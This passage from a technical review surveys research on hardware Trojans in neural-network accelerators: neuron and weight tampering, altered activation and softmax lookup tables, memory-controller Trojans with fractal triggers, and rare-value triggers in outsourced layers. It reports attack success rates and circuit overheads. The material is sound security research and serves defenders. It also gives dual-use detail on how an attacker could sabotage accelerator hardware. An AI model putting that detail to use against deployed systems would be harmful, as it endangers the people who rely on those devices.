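|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15,680 | 27 (0.17%) | 28 (0.18%) | 28,800 | 81 (0.28%) | 98 (0.34%) |
| 2 | 31,360 | 25 (0.08%) | 19 (0.06%) | 50,176 | 216 (0.43%) | 266 (0.53%) |
| 3 | 11,760 | 5 (0.04%) | 16 (0.14%) | 18,432 | 66 (0.36%) | 98 (0.53%) |
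| 4 | 15,680 | 20 (0.13%) | 14 (0.09%) | 2,048 | 9 (0.45%) | 14 (0.66%) |
| 5 | 5,880 | 2 (0.03%) | 23 (0.39%) | 1,024 | 2 (0.15%) | 9 (0.90%) |
| 6 | 150 | 1 (0.67%) | 3 (1.83%) | 180 | 1 (0.55%) | 4 (2.11%) |
| 7 (output) | 10 | 1 (10%) | 2 (22.17%) | 10 | 1 (10%) | 3 (29.30%) |

The attacks in this table succeeded in 97% to 100% of cases. The paper's headline figure is 0.03% of layer 5 in the MNIST network, or about two of 5,880 neurons. In the abstract, this figure is for forcing "a specified class", but in the detailed results it is for the untargeted attack. Forcing a chosen label required changing 0.39% of the layer, or about 23 neurons.

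An attack on a later layer generally needs to change fewer neurons because neurons there affect the answer more directly. A neuron in layer 6 feeds directly into all ten output scores, whereas a neuron in layer 1 responds to a patch of only 3 × 3 pixels, and its value then passes through six more layers, any of which may filter out the change. For example, some layers keep only the largest of every four neighbouring values, so a small increase in one of the other three has no effect.

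The percentages still rise because the layers shrink faster than the number of changes. In the targeted MNIST attack, the number of changes falls about tenfold between layers 1 and 6, from 28 to 3, while the layer size falls more than a hundredfold. The output layer has only ten neurons, so changing one changes 10% of the layer.

The trend is uneven, partly because of the search itself. In layers 2 and 4 of the MNIST network, getting any wrong label took more changes than getting a chosen one. The count for any wrong label can't be the true minimum there, since changes that produce a chosen wrong label also produce a wrong label. The second saliency map may explain the difference, because only the targeted attack could lower neurons as well as raise them.

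Clements and Lao also tried random images as triggers, which usually required fewer changes. In layer 2 of the CIFAR-10 network, a targeted attack required changing about 30 neurons with a random image and 266 with an ordinary photograph. However, a random image is more likely to look suspicious to a person.

Limiting the neurons' values made the attack harder. With random triggers, a targeted attack on layer 5 of the MNIST network required changing about 5 neurons without a limit and 89 with one. Clements and Lao used ReLU for the unlimited networks and tanh for the limited ones, so the limit wasn't the only difference between them. Real chips store numbers in a fixed number of bits, so they always have some limit, as the paper acknowledges. The counts in the table, all from unlimited networks, may therefore be too low for a real chip.

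The altered networks gave the same answers as the originals on all the test images, largely because the Trojan is designed to act only on values recorded from one particular input. A physical trigger that checked only some of those values might make mistakes that the software experiments could not reveal.

Both networks were small, with about 80,500 neurons for MNIST and 100,700 for CIFAR-10. The number of changes in layer 2 was roughly ten times higher for CIFAR-10's photographs than for MNIST's digits, so results for one network may not carry over to another. Xu and colleagues similarly note that researchers had mostly tried hardware attacks on simple designs, not on deployed networks with hundreds of layers and millions of parameters.

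### One input or a reusable pattern

The Trojan responds to one input chosen in advance, whereas the backdoors described earlier respond to a pattern, such as a red square, on any image. If f is the original network, g is the altered one, and x̃ is the chosen input, then g(x̃) is the attacker's label and g(x) = f(x) for every other x.

The method does not extend easily to patterns. Suppose the trigger is a photograph of a truck with a red square in the corner. The recorded values in H_{l-1} depend on the whole photograph, so a photograph of a cat with the same red square would produce different values and the trojan would not activate. Even if it did, the attacker calculated the changes in p for the truck, and they might not change the label of the cat.

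According to *A Survey on Neural Trojans*, networks with pattern backdoors usually learn the pattern from many different images during training, most often through data poisoning. Clements and Lao's attacker has no part in training, so the network never learns anything about the trigger.

This limits what the attacker can do. Clements and Lao give the example of someone who profits from sales of a drug and tampers with a diagnostic device so that it misdiagnoses selected patients. But the attacker has to choose the trigger before the factory makes the chip, and a future patient's scan doesn't exist yet, so they would need some way to feed the prepared image into the device in place of the real scan. A camera presents a similar problem, because two photographs of the same scene almost never have identical pixel values. Clements and Lao suggest that the trigger could accept values that are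 close to the recorded ones, but they did not test how close an image would have to be.

A single-input trigger suits an attacker who controls the input, because standard tests are unlikely to include that exact image. Lee and colleagues note that requiring several such inputs in a row makes accidental discovery even less likely. Xu and colleagues add that an input that only partly matches the trigger does not produce the wrong label, so methods that look for a small pattern behind many misclassifications are of little use against these Trojans.

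Clements and Lao call their attack the first of its kind, but Li, Yu and colleagues (2018) had posted a related one a month earlier, in May. In *Hu-Fu*, the attacker is a company that supplies both the accelerator and the software for preparing models to run on it. The company trains the model so that some of its weights also work as a smaller network with different behaviour. The chip normally uses all the weights, but when a hidden signal arrives, the circuit sets the results from the other weights to zero, leaving only the smaller network.

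On CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues trained the smaller network to confuse airplanes with automobiles. It swapped the two in 92.6% of cases when the signal was on. The full network's accuracy with the signal off was 91.78%, compared with 91.79% for an unaltered one. The success rate fell to 70.4% when they adapted the attack to a chip that divides up its calculations differently.

Li and colleagues argued that a Trojan in hardware alone is too inflexible to make a face-recognition system accept a stranger as a particular authorised person. Clements and Lao's results suggest that hardware alone could do this for one recorded photograph of the stranger. Li and colleagues' smaller network learns the stranger's face from ten photographs, so it does not depend on the chip recognising one exact image.

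### What the circuits would cost

Clements and Lao simulated the effects of their Trojans in software, on graphics processors. They did not build a Trojan circuit or measure the area, power or delay it would add. They expected the Trojans to escape detection methods that compare a chip with a golden model, because so few neurons change, but their neuron counts leave out the trigger circuit.

A year later, Clements and Lao turned to the circuit itself in *Hardware Trojan Design on Neural Networks* (2019), a five-page conference paper. In their survey, Xu and colleagues say the design adds gates to modify the activation function and uses values computed partway through the network as its trigger. They give no figures for its overhead.

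In a simple simulation of a related Trojan, Li and colleagues found that the payload added almost no overhead on an FPGA. The multipliers already had a reset signal, so the payload needed only a trigger wire and one extra gate, which fitted into a logic block that the design was already using. This estimate excludes the circuit that decides when to activate the payload. In *Hardware Trojan Design and Detection with Formal Verification to Deep Neural Network*, Chen, Huang and colleagues inserted Trojans into a circuit for an MNIST network. On average, the Trojans added 0.4% to its area and 0.33% to its power use, with no extra delay.

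*Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) reports measurements from a working FPGA. Neurons in a spiking network communicate through brief pulses instead of continuous values. The tested network identified the four suits of playing cards. When a trigger pattern appeared in the input, the Trojan drove a single neuron in the first layer to its maximum activity, and from then on the network's output was always "hearts".

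One neuron was enough to attack the spiking network, whereas Clements and Lao's attacks on the first layer took about 9 to 98 on average, depending on the network and the trigger. But the spiking network had only four possible answers, and its Trojan did not have to limit the damage to one input. Before the trigger appeared, the Trojan raised the chip's power use from 3.516 to 3.517 watts, an increase of 0.028%. Almost all of the increase came from the circuit that checks for the trigger pattern, and that circuit stays the same size however large the network is.

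## Changing stored activation functions and activation parameters

An attacker who changes a stored activation function might not need a separate circuit to recognise a trigger, as the Trojan that Clements and Lao simulated would. An altered entry in a function table has no effect until a neuron's weighted sum reaches it, so the entry would act as both trigger and payload. Clements and Lao suggested altering activation functions, but no published attack appears to have rewritten the entries of a function table in a neural-network accelerator. The case for such an attack is inferred from how the tables work and from experiments on related circuits.

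### Why chips store these functions

Functions such as sigmoid, tanh and the exponential take much longer to calculate than a multiplication. According to *Mugi* (Price, Vellaisamy and colleagues, 2026), they take tens or even hundreds of clock cycles in software. Other parts of the chip may have to wait for the result. *NPE* (Khan, Khan and colleagues, 2021) considers a processor for the language model BERT that performs 2,048 multiplications per cycle. When BERT reads 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), the processor has to finish a softmax over 512 numbers every 16 cycles to keep up with its multipliers.

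Softmax turns a list of scores into shares that add up to 1. Hardware usually computes it as

softmax(x_i) = e^(x_i − m) / Σ e^(x_j − m)

where m is the largest score in the list. Subtracting m doesn't change the result, but it makes every power zero or negative, which Peltekis, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos (2024), in *Reusing Softmax Hardware Unit for GELU Computation in Transformers*, note makes the exponential easier to approximate. Its value then always lies between 0 and 1.

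A function table stores a function's outputs for evenly spaced inputs, and the chip rounds each input to the nearest stored input. The resulting error is at most half the spacing times the function's steepest slope. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so a table with 256 entries between −4 and 4, spaced 1/32 apart, is off by up to 1/64, or about 0.016. Each extra input bit halves this error but doubles the size of the table.

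Designers can instead store fewer points and join them with straight lines. For an input x between stored points x₀ and x₁, the chip calculates

f(x) ≈ (1 − δ) · f(x₀) + δ · f(x₁), where δ = (x − x₀) / (x₁ − x₀)

This takes extra arithmetic for each input, but halving the spacing now cuts the largest error to about a quarter. The figures below are for tanh between −4 and 4 and exclude rounding error in the stored values.

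| Method | Stored values | Largest error |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 256 | 0.016 |
| Table | 512 | 0.008 |
| Straight lines | 33 | 0.006 |
| Straight lines | 65 | 0.0015 |

Khan and colleagues save more space by using short segments where a curve bends and long ones where it is almost straight. They say fewer than ten segments can be enough for some functions, and they found segmentations that did not reduce BERT's accuracy in their tests.

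### An altered entry in a tanh table

In this example with invented numbers, a lookup table for tanh has 256 entries, one for each 8-bit input code c from −128 to 127, where c stands for a weighted sum of c/32. Each entry holds an integer n from −127 to 127, which stands for an output of n/127. For a sum of 3.0, the chip reads entry 96, which holds 126, or about 0.992; the true value of tanh(3) is 0.995. An attacker overwrites this entry with −127, so a neuron whose sum rounds to 3.0 outputs −1. Sums of 2.97 and 3.03 use the neighbouring entries and still give the right answer.

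Suppose the neuron's output h helps the network to decide between a stop sign and a speed limit sign. The rest of the network contributes the fixed numbers in these two scores:

stop sign = 0.2 + 0.9h

speed limit = 0.6 − 0.3h

With the correct h of 0.992, the scores are 1.09 and 0.30, and the network chooses the stop sign. With an h of −1, they are −0.70 and 0.90, and it chooses the speed limit.

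The alteration shifts the gap between the two scores by 1.2 × 1.992, or about 2.4. If the other neurons had given the stop sign a lead of more than 2.4, the answer would have stayed the same. In a layer with hundreds of neurons, each one usually affects the scores much less than in this example.

How often ordinary inputs reach the entry depends on the distribution of the weighted sums. The next table is based on the assumptions that these sums follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that 1,000 neurons use the function table in each prediction, independently of one another.

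| Altered entry (weighted sum) | Correct output | Largest possible change | Chance that one lookup reaches it | Neurons affected per prediction, on average | Predictions with at least one affected neuron |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 1 in 80 | 12 | Over 99.9% |
| 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.9 | 1 in 250 | 4 | 98% |
| 3.0 | 0.99 | 2.0 | 1 in 7,200 | 0.14 | 13% |
| 3.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1 in 37,000 | 0.03 | 3% |

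Altering the entry for 0 changes about a dozen neurons in every prediction, which would probably reduce clean accuracy. Altering the entry for 3.5 has no effect on 97% of predictions for ordinary inputs, and in the rest it usually changes one neuron in 1,000, which may not be enough to affect the label. The attacker would therefore want a trigger image that drives many neurons to 3.5 at once. Finding one would probably require the trained weights, and the image might look strange to a person.

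When many neurons share a lookup table, an altered entry that any one neuron rarely reaches can be reached much more often by the network as a whole. If one lookup reaches the entry with probability p and a prediction involves N lookups, the prediction reaches it at least once with probability 1 − (1 − p)^N. In this example, about 270 of 10,000 test images would reach the entry for 3.5, although a tester who checks only the final labels might still see nothing wrong.

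A chip may contain several copies of the same table, because a conventional table can serve only one input at a time. Altering one copy would affect only the neurons that the chip assigns to it, so the change would occur less often but also have less effect.

A stored point in a straight-line approximation affects a wider range of inputs than an entry in a table. With points spaced 1/4 apart, changing the one at 3.0 changes the output for inputs between 2.75 and 3.25. Under the same bell curve, about one lookup in 420 falls in that range, compared with one in 7,200 for the table entry. The error is largest at 3.0 and shrinks towards the neighbouring points.

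### Exponential tables in language models

Large language models are built from transformers, which use softmax to weight each token's influence on the others. The base version of BERT has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads that each compute a 512 by 512 grid of exponentials for a full-length input. If an accelerator looks up every exponential in a table, that makes about 38 million lookups per input. Even if only one lookup in a million reached an altered entry, a single input would reach it about 38 times.

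Mugi, an accelerator that Price and colleagues designed for large language models, uses lookup tables for the exponential function and two activation functions, SiLU and GELU. The chip splits each input into an exponent (its rough size) and a mantissa (its leading digits). It rounds the mantissa to 3 bits and stores results only for the most important exponents, because they found that inputs cluster in a narrow range. It uses eight exponents at a time, so one set of softmax inputs draws on about 64 stored results. Because the mantissas are spread evenly, few of those results would be used rarely enough to hide a change.

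Peltekis and colleagues share more hardware, using one circuit for both softmax and GELU. This works because GELU(z) is approximately z times a two-number softmax. The circuit splits e^x into 2^u · 2^v, where u is a whole number and v is a fraction between 0 and 1. Multiplying by 2^u only shifts the binary digits, so the circuit has to approximate only 2^v, which it does with eight straight lines. If each line covers about the same range of v and the values of v are spread evenly, changing one line would affect roughly one exponential in eight, both in attention and in the activation function.

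The entry for e^0 would be the hardest to alter unnoticed, because the largest score always becomes zero after the subtraction and every softmax therefore reads that entry. Entries for very negative inputs normally contribute almost nothing, but an attacker could make them large. Suppose one token has the top score and 100 others score 10 points lower. Each of the 100 has an exponential of about 0.00005, and the top token receives more than 99% of the attention. If the entry for −10 held 1 instead, all 101 tokens would receive equal attention, and the top token's share would fall to about 1%. Price and colleagues report that in the deeper layers they profiled, more of the inputs centre around −10, so ordinary text would probably trigger the altered entry constantly.

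Other new designs also rely on tables. For example, *CIMple* (Ahn, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses a table-based softmax in an attention accelerator. There is at least one published Trojan for transformer accelerators, by Dharavath and colleagues (2026). *FINN-Tro* (Ahmed, Karki and Jungeblut, 2026) cites it as causing severe accuracy loss with very low overhead, but does not specify which part of the accelerator the Trojan alters.

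### Experiments on activation circuits

The closest published attack is probably the one in *Novel Hardware Trojan Attack on Activation Parameters of FPGA-based DNN Accelerators* (Mukherjee and Chakraborty, 2022), which used Trojans to modify activation parameters in two FPGA accelerators. Activation parameters can include any numbers that control an activation function, such as the cap of 6 that ReLU6 adds to ReLU's output, or the trained thresholds that some accelerators compare with each weighted sum. Mukherjee and Chakraborty call the Trojans extremely stealthy and the loss of accuracy significant, but the abstract contains no figures for accuracy or overhead and does not identify the modified parameters.

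Mukherjee and Chakraborty's Trojan does not depend on the detailed architecture of the network, whereas Clements and Lao's attacker needs every weight. It therefore suits a dishonest supplier who builds the accelerator before anyone has chosen a model for it. But an attacker who knows nothing about the model cannot calculate which neurons lead to a particular label, so the reported effect is a general loss of accuracy.

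In *Towards Hardware Trojan Resilient Convolutional Neural Network Accelerators*, Sun, Halak and Kazmierski (2025) simulated attacks on a similar target. They designed accelerators for three small image-recognition networks, MobileNet V2, ShuffleNet V2 and GhostNet, and trained the networks on greyscale photographs of German traffic signs. Each ReLU6 layer has 16 activation units. Four process the centre of the image, where the sign usually is, and the other 12 process the edges. The researchers attacked one unit at a time. When a particular value appeared in the network's intermediate results, the Trojan made the unit output numbers outside the normal range of 0 to 6.

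The table gives the share of images that each network misclassified on the full set of 43 signs. The MobileNet V2 results are for the larger of the two versions tested.

| Attacked unit | MobileNet V2 | ShuffleNet V2 | GhostNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 5% | 5% |
| Multiplier in a convolutional layer | 6% | 8% | 4% |
| ReLU6 unit, image centre | 73% | 88% | 91% |
| ReLU6 unit, image edge | 71% | 68% | 70% |
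| Unit that picks the final label | 100% | 100% | 100% |

One altered activation unit ruined most predictions, even when it processed only the edge of the image. Sun and colleagues conclude that activation units are among the most vulnerable parts of the chip. However, the comparison with multipliers is uneven, because the multiplier Trojan only switched the unit to a less precise mode, whereas the ReLU6 Trojan produced values that the later layers had never received in training. A Trojan that made a multiplier output equally extreme values might have done as much damage.

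In a simpler experiment, Vamsi Krishna, Balasubramanian and Yamuna (2023) put a Trojan in a neuron's activation module. Their paper, *Hardware Trojan Modelling on a FPGA Based Deep Neural Network Accelerator*, reports a 26% drop in the network's "efficiency", which probably means its accuracy.

Ahmed and colleagues also placed a Trojan in a unit that computes activations, in the last layer of an FPGA accelerator. This Trojan changes the network's final scores without changing the activation function. Its most damaging form adds a large number to the score for one class, which reduced accuracy on handwritten digits from 92.96% to 10.12%, about the same as random guessing.

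Related Trojans suggest that such attacks can add little overhead. Grailoo, Leier and Pagliarini, in *Hardware Trojans for Confidence Reduction and Misclassifications on Neural Networks*, designed eight Trojans that need no access to the model. On average, these increased the use of chip resources by about 0.2%, delay by 2% and dynamic power by 3%. The Trojan in *Input-Triggered Hardware Trojan Attack on Spiking Neural Networks*, which drives one neuron to its maximum activity, added 62 LUTs to a design with 44,704. *Tiny Changes, Big Drops* describes Trojans that tamper with stored model parameters and add at most 136 LUTs. Overwriting an existing table entry in the design files or the bitstream would add no logic, but the change would then be permanent.

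The physical evidence that disturbing an activation function can mislead a network comes from fault injection. In *DeepLaser* (2018), researchers used a laser to disturb a chip while it computed ReLU, sigmoid and tanh. They analyzed softmax only on paper. In that analysis, flipping a single bit in one of the numbers could raise its value to 622.08, and the network would choose the corresponding class if the other values stayed the same. An altered exponential table could have a similar effect without a laser, but only if its entries can hold numbers that large. In a design that subtracts the largest score first, entries don't need to hold values above 1, so altering a single entry might produce only a tie.

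### Networks whose neurons are LUTs

Conventional FPGA accelerators rely heavily on dedicated arithmetic blocks to multiply and add, and they keep the weights as separate data. Some researchers instead build networks that use the LUTs as neurons. *A Survey on LUT-based Deep Neural Networks Implemented in FPGAs* (Guo, 2025) reviews several of these designs, which avoid multipliers and produce outputs very quickly.

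One of them, LogicNets, computes a trained neuron's output for every possible combination of inputs. The chip stores only these outputs, so the weights and the activation function no longer exist as separate parts. A neuron with F inputs of β bits each needs a table with 2^(βF) entries. Six 2-bit inputs require 4,096 entries, and nine require 262,144, so designers connect each neuron to only a few others. Another design, PolyLUT-Add, replaces a 4,096-entry table with three 64-entry tables that together handle the same six inputs, which cuts the number of entries by about 95%.

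Guo's survey is about design and performance, and the attacks discussed here are inferences. In a network that stores neurons as lookup tables, changing a stored bit would change a neuron's function directly. Suppose a neuron has three inputs that are each 0 or 1, and it outputs 1 when at least two of them are 1. Its table has eight entries. If an attacker changes the entry for "all three are 1" from 1 to 0, the neuron responds to exactly two active inputs but not to three. No set of weights with a simple threshold could do this. Each input would need a negative weight to turn the neuron off when the other two are active, but negative weights could never reach the threshold, which must be above zero because the neuron outputs 0 when no inputs are active.

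Such an edit would also be far more selective than a change to a shared tanh table, because each neuron has its own stored outputs. In a table of 4,096 entries, an altered entry is used only when six inputs take one particular combination of values. In the first layer these inputs come straight from the image, so an altered entry could act much like a small pattern trigger, taking effect in any picture with the same few pixel values. The attacker would still have to make the change in one neuron's output affect the final label, perhaps by altering entries in later layers too.

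Finding the right bits to change could be difficult because the tables in the design are often larger than the physical LUTs on the chip. Design tools split each table across many LUTs and simplify the logic, so one physical bit may affect several entries in the original table. An attacker who controls the tools could change the table before it is split.

NullaNet, an earlier design, might give an attacker better places to hide a Trojan. It specifies a neuron's output only for some input combinations and leaves the rest as "don't care" entries, which the design tools can fill with whatever values keep the circuit small. Unlike the spare bits in *Malicious LUT*, which could never affect the output, a don't-care entry can affect it if an unusual input produces that combination. An attacker could therefore choose values that make the circuit misbehave on unusual inputs while still matching its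 specification. According to Guo, NullaNet cannot guarantee that its answers for unseen inputs match those of the original network, so a wrong answer would not prove tampering.

LogicNets would be easier to check for tampering because it lists every input combination and converts the quantized model to hardware without losing accuracy. A defender with a trusted copy of the trained model could recompute each table and compare it with the circuit, if they could read the final bitstream.

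## Trojans in memory controllers and single layers (2019 to 2026)

Clements and Lao's attacker had the whole circuit and every trained weight, but someone who supplies only one block of an accelerator usually has much less. Researchers have studied what such a supplier could do from the memory controller, which passes data between the accelerator and its external memory, or from one or a few layers of a network on an FPGA.

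### Finding the image in the memory traffic

Zhao, Hu and colleagues, in *Memory Trojan Attack on Neural Network Accelerators* (2019), considered an attacker who sells a memory controller as an IP core. The attacker doesn't know the model, and every other part of the system is trustworthy. An accelerator's own buffers typically hold only 100 to 300 kilobytes, so weights, input images and the results passing between layers all go through the controller, where a Trojan can read and change any of them.

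The Trojan activates when it detects a trigger image in the memory traffic. The same group extended the work a year later in *Practical Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Memory Trojaning* (Hu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) and found that images made up less than 1% of the data read in every case they simulated. Searching all the traffic for the trigger would therefore waste power and cause false alarms.

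The Trojan locates the images by counting reads and writes. Most image classifiers end in a fully connected layer, in which every neuron has a separate weight for every input. To compute this layer, the chip reads many weights but writes few results. The first layer uses few weights and produces many results. A sudden drop in the ratio of reads to writes therefore means the chip has finished one image and is about to fetch the next.

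The last layer of VGG16, an image classifier, has about 4.1 million weights and 1,000 outputs. If every number crosses the memory bus once, the chip reads about 4,100 numbers for each one it writes in that layer. In the first layer, it reads about 152,000 numbers and writes 3.2 million, a ratio of 0.05. The ratio of reads to writes therefore falls by a factor of about 86,000 from the last layer to the first. Hu and colleagues found that it seldom fell by more than half between other layers. The method might fail on a network that doesn't end in a large fully connected layer.

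### A fractal as the trigger

Recognising the trigger is difficult because the controller receives the image in fragments. One memory request carries 64 bytes, which the researchers treat as a patch of 8 by 8 pixels. The camera also adds noise, and software usually crops, rotates or resizes the image before it reaches the chip, so a marker at a fixed position could move or disappear. A circuit that recognised objects could handle these problems, but it would be too large to hide.

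Zhao and colleagues chose a fractal image as the trigger. A fractal is a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales, so patches from different parts of the image look alike, which is rarely true of a photograph. The Trojan converts each patch to black and white and picks a reference patch with a suitable share of black pixels. It then counts the later patches that closely match the reference and activates when there are enough.

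Hu and colleagues tested this on a trigger image of 900 by 900 pixels.

| Change to the trigger image | How often the Trojan activated |
|---|---|
| Cropped to 800 × 800 | About 100% |
| Cropped to 256 × 256 | 89% |
| Shrunk to 300 × 300, then cropped to 256 × 256 | 95% |
| Rotated by up to 20° | 100% |
| Rotated by up to 40° | 97.3% |
| Blurred | Almost 100% |
| Cropped to 256 × 256, rotated by up to 40° and blurred | 91% |

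The 256 by 256 crop keeps only 8% of the original pixels. Such a trigger is more practical than the exact image that Clements and Lao's Trojan requires, because an attacker could perhaps print the pattern and hold it up to a camera. But the experiments covered only digital changes to the image.

Ordinary images almost never activated the Trojan. Of the roughly 1.28 million photographs in ImageNet, a standard image collection, 0.02% (about 256) activated it by accident. None did when the Trojan used two reference patches instead of one.

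### Corrupting results or replacing the image

After the trigger appears, the payload stays active for a preset time, so it can also affect the images that follow. In the untargeted version, the controller replaces a random share of each layer's results with zeros as it writes them to memory. The researchers tested this on ResNet34, another common image classifier. Zeroing 30% of the results of its convolutional layers, which scan the image with small filters, cut accuracy by 95%. This drop is relative, so a normal accuracy of about 73% would fall to about 4%.

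In the fully connected layers, accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the share of zeros, so an attacker could choose how much damage to do. The weights in memory remain intact, and the network works normally again when the payload switches off.

Forcing a chosen label is harder without the weights. The controller could replace the input with a stored picture of the target class, but storing a full-size picture would take about 40 times the area of the Trojan that Hu and colleagues designed, and pictures of 32 by 32 pixels or smaller almost never worked. They instead stored an adversarial patch, a small pattern optimised to make a network choose a particular label whatever else is in the image. A patch of 16 by 16 pixels succeeded in less than 2% of cases on its own, but in more than 80% when the Trojan also blanked out the area around it.

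That figure is for the four networks the researchers used to design the patch. On four others it was still above 60%, which suggests that an attacker doesn't need the victim's model. But those four were all versions of VGG or ResNet, and the researchers had used other versions of both to design the patch, so the patch might do worse on an unrelated network.

In a 28-nanometre design, the targeted Trojan added 0.24% to the area of the memory controller and the untargeted one 0.09%. For a whole accelerator the size of the first TPU, the increase was less than 0.001%. Hu and colleagues estimated these areas from a circuit design and simulated the loss of accuracy in software, so nobody has shown the complete attack working on a chip. Zhao and colleagues mention a defence that disguises memory-access patterns, but consider it impractical for accelerators because it adds so many memory accesses.

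### Using rare layer outputs as a trigger

A company that has trained a network may pay an outside designer to turn it into an FPGA circuit. In *A Stealthy Hardware Trojan Exploiting the Architectural Vulnerability of Deep Learning Architectures*, Odetola, Mohammed and Hasan (2019) assume that this designer is the attacker. The designer has the network's structure, its weights and some validation images for checking the circuit, but not the training or test data.

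In the input interception attack, the network's intermediate results trigger the Trojan. The attacker runs 100 validation images through the network and records the outputs of one layer. These roughly follow a bell curve, and the attacker picks a range between three and four standard deviations from the mean, where few outputs fall. When any output of that layer lands in this range, the Trojan replaces the next input image with one stored on the chip, and then resets. The circuit still computes every layer correctly for the replacement image.

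In a test with 1,000 images, 20 activated the Trojan. Each activation affects one later image, so the attack could lower accuracy by at most about 2 percentage points. Odetola and colleagues don't report how many images the network misclassified. The Trojan added 381 LUTs (0.9%) to LeNet, a small network for handwritten digits, and 364 (2.1%) to a network for CIFAR-10. The percentages differ mainly because the second design is smaller. The Trojan increased delay by at most 0.03%.

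Ordinary images activate the Trojan, so the attacker doesn't need to supply a special one. But the attacker can't choose which image the network gets wrong, so the attack would be of little use to someone who wanted a camera to misread one particular sign.

As a defence, Odetola and colleagues proposed dividing the layers among several unrelated designers. They argued that a designer with only a few layers couldn't judge how well a Trojan would work or how often it would activate. Two years later, members of the same group published two attacks that work under these conditions.

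### A designer who has only the middle layers

In *SoWaF*, Odetola and Hasan (2021) assume that the owner keeps the first and last layers and sends out only the middle ones. The attacker never sees an input image or a label. The Trojan monitors one output of one layer and activates when that output falls in a range that was rare during validation. It then shuffles the layer's weights, so the circuit applies them to the wrong inputs. In pooling layers, which condense results and have no weights, it shuffles the feature maps (the grids of results that each filter produces).

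Shuffling the weights can change a result completely, even though every weight keeps its value. The neuron in the first example, with inputs 2 and 1 and weights 3 and −4, has a weighted sum of 2. With the weights swapped, the sum is −4 × 2 + 3 × 1 = −5, which ReLU turns into 0. In a small trial, Odetola and Hasan shuffled the weights of one layer, and 72% of its outputs changed by more than 95%.

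They then added the Trojan to five different layers of two small networks. According to the abstract, this added less than 2.36% to the logic and less than 0.61% to the delay, but the detailed results include a case where the number of flip-flops (one-bit storage cells) rose by 3.2%. Attacks on the second and third convolutional layers used 26% to 285% more blocks of on-chip memory, which an owner might well notice. Attacks on the other three layers used no extra memory.

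The Trojan activated five to nine times per 200 images. Odetola and Hasan do not report the accuracy of the altered networks, so the Trojan's effect on the final labels is unknown.

Odetola, Khalid and colleagues (2021) examined in *FeSHI* how much data an attacker needs to find a rare range of values. The owner has to give the designer some sample inputs and outputs for the middle layers so the designer can check the circuit. A few samples were enough. In one layer of LeNet, the range of values for 50 images differed by only 2.73% from the range for 100.

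They also compared triggers that check a whole layer, one channel (the outputs of one filter) or a single output. The table uses their example of a layer with 3,456 outputs. The last column is a calculation that assumes the outputs are independent and follow a bell curve, and that the trigger responds to any output more than three standard deviations above the mean.

| What the Trojan checks | Number of outputs | Relative size of the trigger circuit | Images that activate it |
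|---|---|---|---|
| Whole layer | 3,456 | Largest | 99% |
| One channel | 576 | Medium | 54% |
| One output | 1 | Smallest | 0.1% |

A Trojan that checks the whole layer therefore needs a much narrower range. The researchers aimed for a range that would trigger the Trojan on at most 10% of images. Another version switches between five ranges depending on the current input, which makes it harder for a tester to find values that reliably activate the Trojan. On an FPGA board, the attack in *FeSHI* used up to 2% more LUTs and could cause wrong labels from any layer tested.

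Dividing a network among suppliers therefore doesn't prevent sabotage, but it probably makes it harder to force the network to give a particular label, because a designer without the last layer can't see which results lead to which label.

### Altering a few sensitive weights

Most weights in a network have little effect on its accuracy, so an attacker who alters them at random wastes effort. In a June preprint, *Robust Stealthy High-Impact Malicious Hardware Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, Frman, Moulood and colleagues (2026) searched for the few weights that affect accuracy most. They assume the attacker knows the network's structure and all its weights.

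The search alters 100 weights at a time and measures the network's accuracy. If accuracy falls by more than 0.5 percentage points, it splits the group in half and tests each half, continuing down to single weights. On small models, this took 65 seconds on average, compared with 780 seconds for testing every weight separately, and the resulting attacks did almost as much damage.

The Trojan activates when a rare combination of signals, with an estimated probability of 1 in 100,000, occurs inside the chip. It then either sets the chosen weights to zero or flips their signs. If a weight w multiplies an input x, zeroing w changes the neuron's sum by wx, while flipping its sign changes it by 2wx. Flipping did more damage in all five tests.

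| Network and task | Original accuracy | Weights zeroed | Accuracy after zeroing | Signs flipped | Accuracy after flipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, types of date fruit | 91.1% | 7 | 65% | 3 | 54% |
| Fully connected, heart disease | 89% | 4 | 56% | 2 | 47% |
| Fully connected, clothing | 88.7% | 12 | 83% | 12 | 57% |
| Convolutional, clothing | 92.7% | 6 | 56% | 2 | 12.8% |
| Convolutional, cancer in tissue images | 91.9% | 5 | 59.8% | 6 | 42.3% |

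Frman and colleagues report average accuracy losses of 26.7% for zeroing and 48.1% for flipping. These are percentage points, calculated by subtracting the accuracy after the attack from the accuracy before it. As a share of the original accuracy, the losses average about 29% and 53%. The attack changed between 2 and 12 weights, and the 5 to 7 given in the paper are averages. The results tables label them "neurons", although the text describes changes to individual weights.

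Each of the two medical tasks has two possible answers, so an accuracy of 42% or 47% is worse than random guessing. The heart disease test used only 61 patients, so each one accounts for 1.6 percentage points of accuracy.

Zeroing carefully chosen weights lowered accuracy by an average of 26.7 points, compared with 9.3 points when the researchers zeroed the same number of weights at random. They say that the attacker has no training or test data, but their search measures accuracy on validation images from each dataset, so an attacker without any data would need another way to choose the weights.

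*Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv, 2025) describes an attack that flips the signs of large weights in a network's early layers, at most one per filter, without using any data or running the model. Flipping two signs in ResNet-50 cut its ImageNet accuracy by 99.8% relative to the original. Flipping up to 100,000 signs at random had no consistent effect on many networks. The attacker overwrites weights in memory, for example with malware or Rowhammer, but a Trojan that changed the same weights should do the same damage.

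The damage depended heavily on the weight's position. In ShuffleNetV2, a small network, one flip in the first ten layers cut accuracy by 93.9%, while one in the last ten cut it by 0.01%. An early filter processes every part of every image, so damaging it affects almost everything the network does. Clements and Lao generally needed fewer changes in later layers, but they were trying to change the answer for one input and leave all others alone.

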